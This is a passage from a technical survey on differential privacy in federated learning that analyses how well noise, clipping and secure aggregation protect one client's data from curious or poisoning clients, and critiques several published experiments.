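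Later methods have reduced these drawbacks. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) introduces CafCor, in which clients share random numbers so that they can add correlated noise before robust aggregation. Its accuracy is close to that of central differential privacy, even if malicious clients collude with an untrusted server. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for Allouah and colleagues' assumption that gradients have a maximum size, but its experiments used only small networks on handwritten digits.

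*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) has the result that best fits a maliciously curious client. It assumes a trusted server and protects all of a client's data rather than individual records. Its lower bound on the error applies to any method, and an algorithm in which the server adds the noise reaches that bound. When the server is trusted, clients therefore don't need to add their own noise to get the best accuracy that privacy and robustness allow.

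## What differential privacy guarantees against a hostile client

Encryption and outlier filters do not stop a client from studying the model it receives. Differential privacy (DP) adds noise to the model, and that noise remains no matter who studies it. How well DP protects one client's data from another depends on who adds the noise, who else knows part of it, and whether the guarantee covers a single record or everything a client holds.

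### Who adds the noise

*Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) sorts the versions of DP by whom a patient must trust when hospitals train a model together. The table below adds distributed DP, which *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) defines as a guarantee that a group of clients provides jointly, without a trusted central party.

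| Version | Who adds the noise | Whom the patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local DP, strict sense | The patient, before giving the hospital anything | Nobody |
| Silo-level DP | Each hospital, before sending its update | Their own hospital |
| Shuffle DP | Each hospital, after which a shuffler mixes the messages so that the server can't tell who sent which | Their own hospital and the shuffler |
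| Distributed DP | Each hospital adds a share, and secure aggregation reveals only the total | Their own hospital, the secure aggregation and enough of the other hospitals |
| Central DP | The server, after combining the updates | Their own hospital and the server |

In much of the federated learning literature, including the work of Yue and colleagues on maliciously curious clients, "local DP" means noise that a client adds to its own update. When the client is a silo, meaning an institution such as a hospital, this is silo-level DP, since the patients have already handed over their records.

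Lowy and Razaviyayn would add the other hospitals to the last row. They describe central DP as protection against an outsider who sees the final trained model, but another client also sees every intermediate model. Central DP protects against that client only if the server adds noise in every round before sending the model out and $\varepsilon$ accounts for all of those models. The patient then has to trust the server but not the other clients.

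Silo-level DP needs neither condition. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds even if the server and all the other silos collude against one hospital.

### One record or a whole client

Lowy and Razaviyayn recommend client-level protection for phones, where one client is one person with many text messages. They recommend record-level protection for hospitals, banks and schools, because each record belongs to a different person.

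The choice between record-level and client-level DP determines which attacks the guarantee covers. Record-level DP limits what a rival hospital can learn about one patient's scan through gradient inversion or membership inference. It does not hide facts about the hospital as a whole, such as whether it has started treating a rare disease, because those facts depend on many records and replacing one barely changes them. Only client-level DP limits that kind of property inference.

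A record-level guarantee implies a client-level one, but usually a very weak one. Replacing all $n$ of a client's records takes $n$ single replacements, and each can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The client-level guarantee is therefore $n\varepsilon$, with a larger $\delta$. A hospital with 1,000 records and a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 has a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, which is worthless. It would need a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 to get a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 1.

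The same arithmetic applies to repeated secrets. If a phone number appears in 20 emails and each email counts as a record, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per email weakens to $\varepsilon = 20$ for the phone number.

### What the server sees and what a client sees

Suppose ten clients each take one step, and each adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its gradient before uploading it. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient that is too long, ensures that one record can shift a client's upload by at most $\Delta$.

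Without secure aggregation, the server reads the victim's upload $u_v = g_v + n_v$, where $g_v$ is the clipped gradient and $n_v$ is the noise. The server has to detect a shift of at most $\Delta$ in noise of size $\sigma$.

A curious client receives only the average $G$ of the ten uploads. It multiplies by ten and subtracts its own upload $u_a$, including the noise, which it drew itself:

$$10\,G - u_a = \sum_{k \neq a} g_k + \sum_{k \neq a} n_k .$$

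The variances of independent noise add up, so the combined noise from nine clients has variance $9\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $3\sigma$. The victim's record still shifts the sum by at most $\Delta$. The client must therefore detect the same signal as the server, but in noise with three times the standard deviation. With $N$ clients, the factor is $\sqrt{N-1}$.

A standard rule converts this into $\varepsilon$. For values below 1, Gaussian noise gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if

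$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} .$$

Tripling the noise cuts $\varepsilon$ to a third, so if another client faces three times as much noise as the server does, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.9 against the server in one round corresponds to 0.3 against that client.

This advantage shrinks when clients collude, because they can pool what they know and subtract all their own noise. If five of the ten collude, the noise of the other five remains, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\sigma$. If nine collude, only the victim's own noise remains, as it does against the server. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this worst case as a benchmark, in which an adversary who controls every other client should learn no more than the victim's value plus its noise.

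The definition by Lowy and Razaviyayn also assumes the worst case, so the $\varepsilon$ of a silo-level guarantee is the one that applies against the server. A smaller $\varepsilon$ applies against a client, but only if the other clients add their noise and keep it secret.

Some aggregation rules remove the advantage even without collusion. Krum outputs a single client's update, so an attacker who receives it sees that client's signal masked only by that client's own noise. The victim loses the factor of three but keeps its silo-level guarantee, because choosing among noisy updates can't remove the noise in them.

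Krum needs more central noise than plain averaging does. With ten clients, one client can shift an average by at most a tenth of the range of its update. Under Krum, a change in one client's update can change which update the server picks, and so can shift the result by the full range. The server therefore has to add ten times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

Clients also know less than the server about who is taking part. If the server picks 1,000 of 1,000,000 phones at random, another phone can't tell whether the victim was among them. For an observer who doesn't know, a one-round $\varepsilon$ of 1 falls to

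$$\ln\big(1 + 0.001\,(e - 1)\big) \approx 0.0017 .$$

The server made the selection, so the guarantee against it is still the full 1. Lowy and Razaviyayn apply the same principle to records. Each silo draws a random batch of records and keeps the selection secret, which strengthens the guarantee against both the server and the other clients.

### Clients that leave out their noise

In distributed DP, each client adds only part of the noise needed for the total to reach a target. For a target standard deviation of $\sigma$ and ten clients, each adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/10$. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) shows that the total then equals what a trusted server would have added. The noise on each update has a standard deviation of only about $0.32\sigma$, which gives little protection, so the scheme depends on secure aggregation to hide individual updates.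 *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) likewise notes that if an honest-but-curious server receives gradients separately, the small amount of noise on each one does not give a meaningful guarantee.

A malicious client can weaken this protection by adding no noise, and under secure aggregation nobody can see this. Omitting the noise gives the client itself little advantage, because it could subtract its own noise anyway, but it weakens the protection against everyone else who sees the model. Clients that share their noise with an attacker have the same effect. *SPEED* (2020), a protocol in which several "teacher" models vote on labels, treats teachers that reveal their noise as having added none.

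The table shows the shortfall with ten clients and how much more variance each would have to add for the honest clients alone to reach the target.

| Clients whose noise is missing or known to the attacker | Noise left | Variance each client must add, relative to the original share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.95\sigma$ | 1.1 times |
| 3 | $0.84\sigma$ | 1.4 times |
| 5 | $0.71\sigma$ | 2 times |
| 9 | $0.32\sigma$ | 10 times |

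These figures are consistent with two statements that seem to conflict. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* reports that the guarantee weakens gradually as more clients turn malicious, while *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* warns that the extra noise needed grows quickly. The guarantee weakens only a little with the first few dishonest clients, but sharply once they are a majority. A federation has to choose in advance how many dishonest clients it will tolerate, and the extra noise reduces accuracy even if every client turns out to be honest.

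Ordinary dropouts cause the same shortfall in noise. *Dordis* (2022) has clients add more noise than necessary and lets the server remove the surplus once it knows who has dropped out. Its proof against malicious participants also accounts for the noise an adversary can subtract because it controls some clients.

*Distributed HDMM* (2025), a protocol for answering statistical queries about many clients' data, seems to take a more relaxed view. The paper accepts that corrupt clients may reduce or omit their noise, but argues that this only makes the results wrong and does not harm the confidentiality of honest clients' inputs. That is correct for the individual inputs, which secure aggregation hides. But the total still has less noise than planned, so the DP guarantee against anyone who sees it is weaker unless the honest clients' noise is enough by itself.

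Another approach, used in *VDDP* (2025), is to have servers add the noise and prove that they drew it correctly. Each server generates its noise from two random seeds, a secret one of its own and one from a verifier, so it can't choose the noise to its advantage. The proofs can also leak information, so the privacy analysis has to include them.

### Why a correct guarantee survives poisoning

A poisoning client changes the model on which honest clients compute their gradients, and it can choose each false update after seeing all the earlier models. The definition of silo-level DP accounts for this. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's version, everything a silo sends during training must satisfy the DP inequality "for any fixed settings of other silos' messages and data".

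In each round, the victim receives a model, which may be poisoned, and computes a gradient for each record. It clips any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length and adds noise chosen to hide a gradient of length $C$. Poisoning may make one image's gradient a thousand times longer than usual, as in the attack by Wei and colleagues that makes the model fail on one class, but clipping still reduces it to $C$. The guarantee for the round is therefore the same on a poisoned model as on an unpoisoned one.

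*Distributed HDMM* relies on similar reasoning. A malicious party may corrupt the matrix that determines what the clients measure, which could make the results more sensitive to one person's data. But each client calculates that sensitivity itself and sets its noise accordingly.

Over several rounds the attacker can adapt. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the victim's messages in two rounds, and $a$ whatever the attacker does in between. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and leaving out $\delta$ for simplicity,

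$$\frac{P(m_1, a, m_2 \mid D)}{P(m_1, a, m_2 \mid D')} = \frac{P(m_1 \mid D)}{P(m_1 \mid D')} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid m_1)}{P(a \mid m_1)} \cdot \frac{P(m_2 \mid m_1, a, D)}{P(m_2 \mid m_1, a, D')} \le e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot 1 \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} .$$

The middle fraction is 1 because the attacker chooses $a$ based only on $m_1$ and never sees the data. The last fraction is at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$ because the second round's guarantee holds for any model the attacker may have caused. The total privacy loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ for any $a$ the attacker chooses.

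This is adaptive composition. Simple addition is wasteful over many rounds, and Lowy and Razaviyayn use two sharper results. One is the advanced composition theorem in Dwork and Roth's textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). For $T$ rounds of $\varepsilon$ each, it gives a total of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2T \ln(1/\delta')} + T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1),$$

in return for adding a small $\delta'$ to the total $\delta$. For 100 rounds at 0.1 and a $\delta'$ of $10^{-5}$, this is about 5.9, whereas simple addition gives 10. The other is the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues (2016), which tracks the cost of Gaussian noise more closely. They also mention a composition theorem by Kairouz and colleagues (2015).

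The proof requires a fixed limit on the number of rounds. A client that slows training, as in the sign-flipping attack, may tempt the operator to continue until the model is good enough, and each extra round increases $\varepsilon$. If the federation stops when it reaches its planned $\varepsilon$, the guarantee holds but the model is worse.

### What poisoning can still change

Differential privacy sets an upper bound on how much a model can leak, and most models leak much less than that. Poisoning by a hostile client can bring the actual leakage closer to the bound, so the size of the bound matters.

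For membership inference, the ceiling follows directly from the definition of DP. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that make the attacker declare a record to be in the training data. Then

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta .$$

Tramèr and colleagues' poisoning attack identified 59% of the training pictures with one false positive per 1,000, in a model trained without DP. At that false positive rate, and ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 would limit any attack to 0.33% and an $\varepsilon$ of 3.3 to 2.7%. The published $\varepsilon$ for Gboard's Spanish model, 8.9, gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain an attack at this rate. At one false positive per million, the same $\varepsilon$ would still limit an attack to 0.7%.

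### Noise that seems to help the attacker

Three experiments on client attackers also tested noise or clipping, and two of them seem to contradict the theory.

Yue and colleagues had honest clients add noise at strengths of 3, 5 and 7, and they estimate the corresponding $\varepsilon$ at 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2. During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise led to lower reconstruction error than no defence, whether the attacker only watched or planted a backdoor. Later in training, the strongest noise made reconstruction harder.

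On a given model, extra noise can't help the best possible attacker, because anyone who has the update with noise of strength 3 could add more noise to produce the update with strength 7. The lower error must therefore come from imperfections in the attack or from the effect of noise on training. Noise slows learning, which keeps the model in the early phase when every image produces a large gradient. A large gradient may reveal more than a small one, but clipping and noise still keep the leak within the differential privacy bound.

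The experiment also doesn't measure the DP guarantee, because it compares training with noise to training without noise, whereas DP compares two noisy runs whose data differ in one record. An attacker whose autoencoder draws a plausible digit may get a low pixel error without learning anything about the victim's digit.

The values of $\varepsilon$ also overstate the privacy loss to this attacker. They apply to someone who sees one client's noisy update, but under plain averaging the attacker faces the combined noise of nine clients. By the derivation above, a noise strength of 3 then acts roughly like a strength of 9, which is more than the strongest setting tested.

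### A probe that claims to get past DP

Al Mamun and colleagues claim more. Their poisoning makes a model memorise a secret number, and they confirm that noisy training stops the model from producing it. They then try a different way of reading the model. For each candidate number, the probe measures the model's loss on the number and on versions with a few digits changed, and computes

$$\frac{\text{average loss of the altered versions} - \text{loss of the candidate}}{\text{loss of the candidate}} .$$

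A memorised number should score highest because the model's loss is low on that number and high on its neighbours. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the parameters but not the shape of the loss surface.

Probing the loss surface does not weaken a DP guarantee, because anyone can calculate that surface from the parameters, and no calculation on the output of a DP algorithm can weaken its guarantee. Researchers call this the post-processing property, and it also applies to probes that nobody has invented yet.

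Their results agree with the theory. The table gives the results for the poisoned model. The last column shows how many standard deviations the secret's score was from the average decoy's.

| Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$ | Validation loss | Secret's rank | Distance from average decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 | −0.67 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 | −0.59 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 | 0.22 |
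| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First | 2.92 |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First | 17.62 |

The secret ranks first only where $\varepsilon$ is infinite, which means that differential privacy gives no guarantee. In the last row, the noise is one ten-thousandth of the clipping limit. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the secret scored below the average decoy. If the decoys' scores were roughly bell-shaped, about three quarters of them scored higher than the secret, and it could reach the top 100 only if there were at most about 130 candidates. In models without poisoning, the secret was outside the top 100 at every noise level, but Al Mamun and colleagues give no scores for those runs.

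The guarantee is much stronger than a place in the top 100 suggests. If a random nine-digit number appears in one record, any attacker's chance of guessing it correctly is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/10^9 + \delta$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the first term is about 0.002%.

The test is also narrow, with one secret, one small model (GPT-2 Small) and no federation. But Al Mamun and colleagues are right that DP made the model much worse here. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the validation loss was 4.81. If this is the usual loss per token, the model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 120 equally likely tokens, compared with two at the lowest noise. None of their settings gave both a useful model and a finite $\varepsilon$.

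### Clipping without noise

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the two parts of DP, clipping and Gaussian noise, separately against their attack, which recovers exact sentences from the combined update. Without a defence, the attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences from a small language model. It recovered none at any non-zero noise level they tried, but still recovered 100 with clipping alone.

Clipping alone did not stop the attack because it scales the whole gradient by the same factor. If a sentence produces gradients of 5 and 3 for two of its words, for example, clipping might halve them to 2.5 and 1.5. The attack checks whether enough of a sentence's words appear in the update at about the same scale, whatever that scale is, and both words still appear at one half. Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and DP needs that limit to set the noise, but clipping without noise provides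 no guarantee.

The noise result is encouraging but doesn't establish a level of protection. Shrikanth and colleagues did not connect their noise levels to an $\varepsilon$, and the attack relies on close numerical agreement, which even modest noise may disrupt. An attacker who expected noise could loosen the checks and accept some errors, and only a calculated $\varepsilon$ would guarantee a level of protection against that attacker.

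### The cost in accuracy

The extra noise that hides a client's data from other clients also makes the model worse. If ten clients each add noise $\sigma$, the average has noise $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or $0.32\sigma$. A trusted server would need only $0.1\sigma$ for the same guarantee, because one client accounts for only a tenth of the average. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove that, for a broad class of algorithms and for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a gap of this size is unavoidable. In their results, the privacy error depends on the number of silos $N$, the records per silo $n$ and the number of parameters $d$. The last column gives the relative error for ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

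| Who adds the noise | Error due to privacy, up to constants and logarithms | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n N)$ | 1 |
| Each hospital | $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n \sqrt{N})$ | 3.2 |
| Each patient | $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon \sqrt{nN})$ | 100 |

A secure shuffler can close the gap between the first two rows without a trusted server, as long as each hospital adds at least a little noise.

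Noise barely reduces accuracy in some small problems. The error due to privacy is smaller than the ordinary statistical error when the number of parameters $d$ is below about $n\varepsilon^2$, which for 1,000 records and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means about 1,000 parameters. Lowy and Razaviyayn predicted medical costs from seven features of 1,338 people, and from an $\varepsilon$ of 2 upwards their method did about as well as ordinary federated averaging without noise. These results don't apply directly to neural networks, which have far more parameters and non-convex losses, and they leave that case open.

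Yue and colleagues measured how much accuracy a small neural network loses under DP. When the attacker only watched, going from no noise to an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 80.9% to 77.8%, and on clothing images from 73.4% to 59.2%. The loss was much larger when the attacker also poisoned the training. Under a backdoor attack, adding noise cut accuracy on clothing images from 58.9% to 16.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. DP still limits what the attacker learns in such a case, but it doesn't keep the model useful.

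### What federations use

The best-documented large deployment is Gboard, where the server adds the noise (Xu and Zhang, 2025). This protects against other clients because a phone receives only models that already contain the noise. However, as the membership calculation showed, the published $\varepsilon$ of 8.9 for the Spanish model sets a high upper limit on how well an attacker can infer membership. In practice, a single phone also rarely receives successive models, so an attacker using one has little to analyze.

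Federations of institutions are harder to protect this way because they have few clients to share the noise, and their members may not want to trust the server. Much of the research on them tries to reduce the accuracy lost to local noise. *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed specifically against curious clients, tested only in simulation. Each client adds noise layer by layer, skipping layers with small weights on the grounds that they matter little to the model's predictions and so to an attacker. In the other layers, it adds more noise where the local model closely resembles the global one, on the assumption that the global model then reveals more about that client.

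The experiment used 100 clients, ten of which trained in each of 400 rounds. One client observed the global model and used a generative network to try to reconstruct the others' images, much as in the attack by Hitaj and colleagues.

| Accuracy | Uniform noise | Best rival method | *LaDP-FL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of photographs, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 58.4% | 73.9% | 77.8% |
| 10 classes of photographs, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 70.6% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
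| 100 classes of photographs, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| 100 classes of photographs, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 22.1% | 39.3% | 40.4% |

The gains over uniform noise are large, but the guarantee behind them is doubtful. The $\delta$ is 0.02, which would allow a procedure to publish each record in full with a probability of 2%. Li and colleagues also prove the guarantee only for each round separately. For a client that takes part in about 40 of the 400 rounds, simple addition gives an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and a $\delta$ of 0.8, which is close to no guarantee.

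The method also does not meet the conditions for DP. The noise level depends on the client's private model, so it can reveal something about the data. Layers that a client uploads without noise have no protection.

Li and colleagues assume a fully trusted server, which could add the noise after combining the updates. $\varepsilon$ would then bound what curious clients could learn, and with ten clients per round the model would need about a third as much noise as when each client adds its own.
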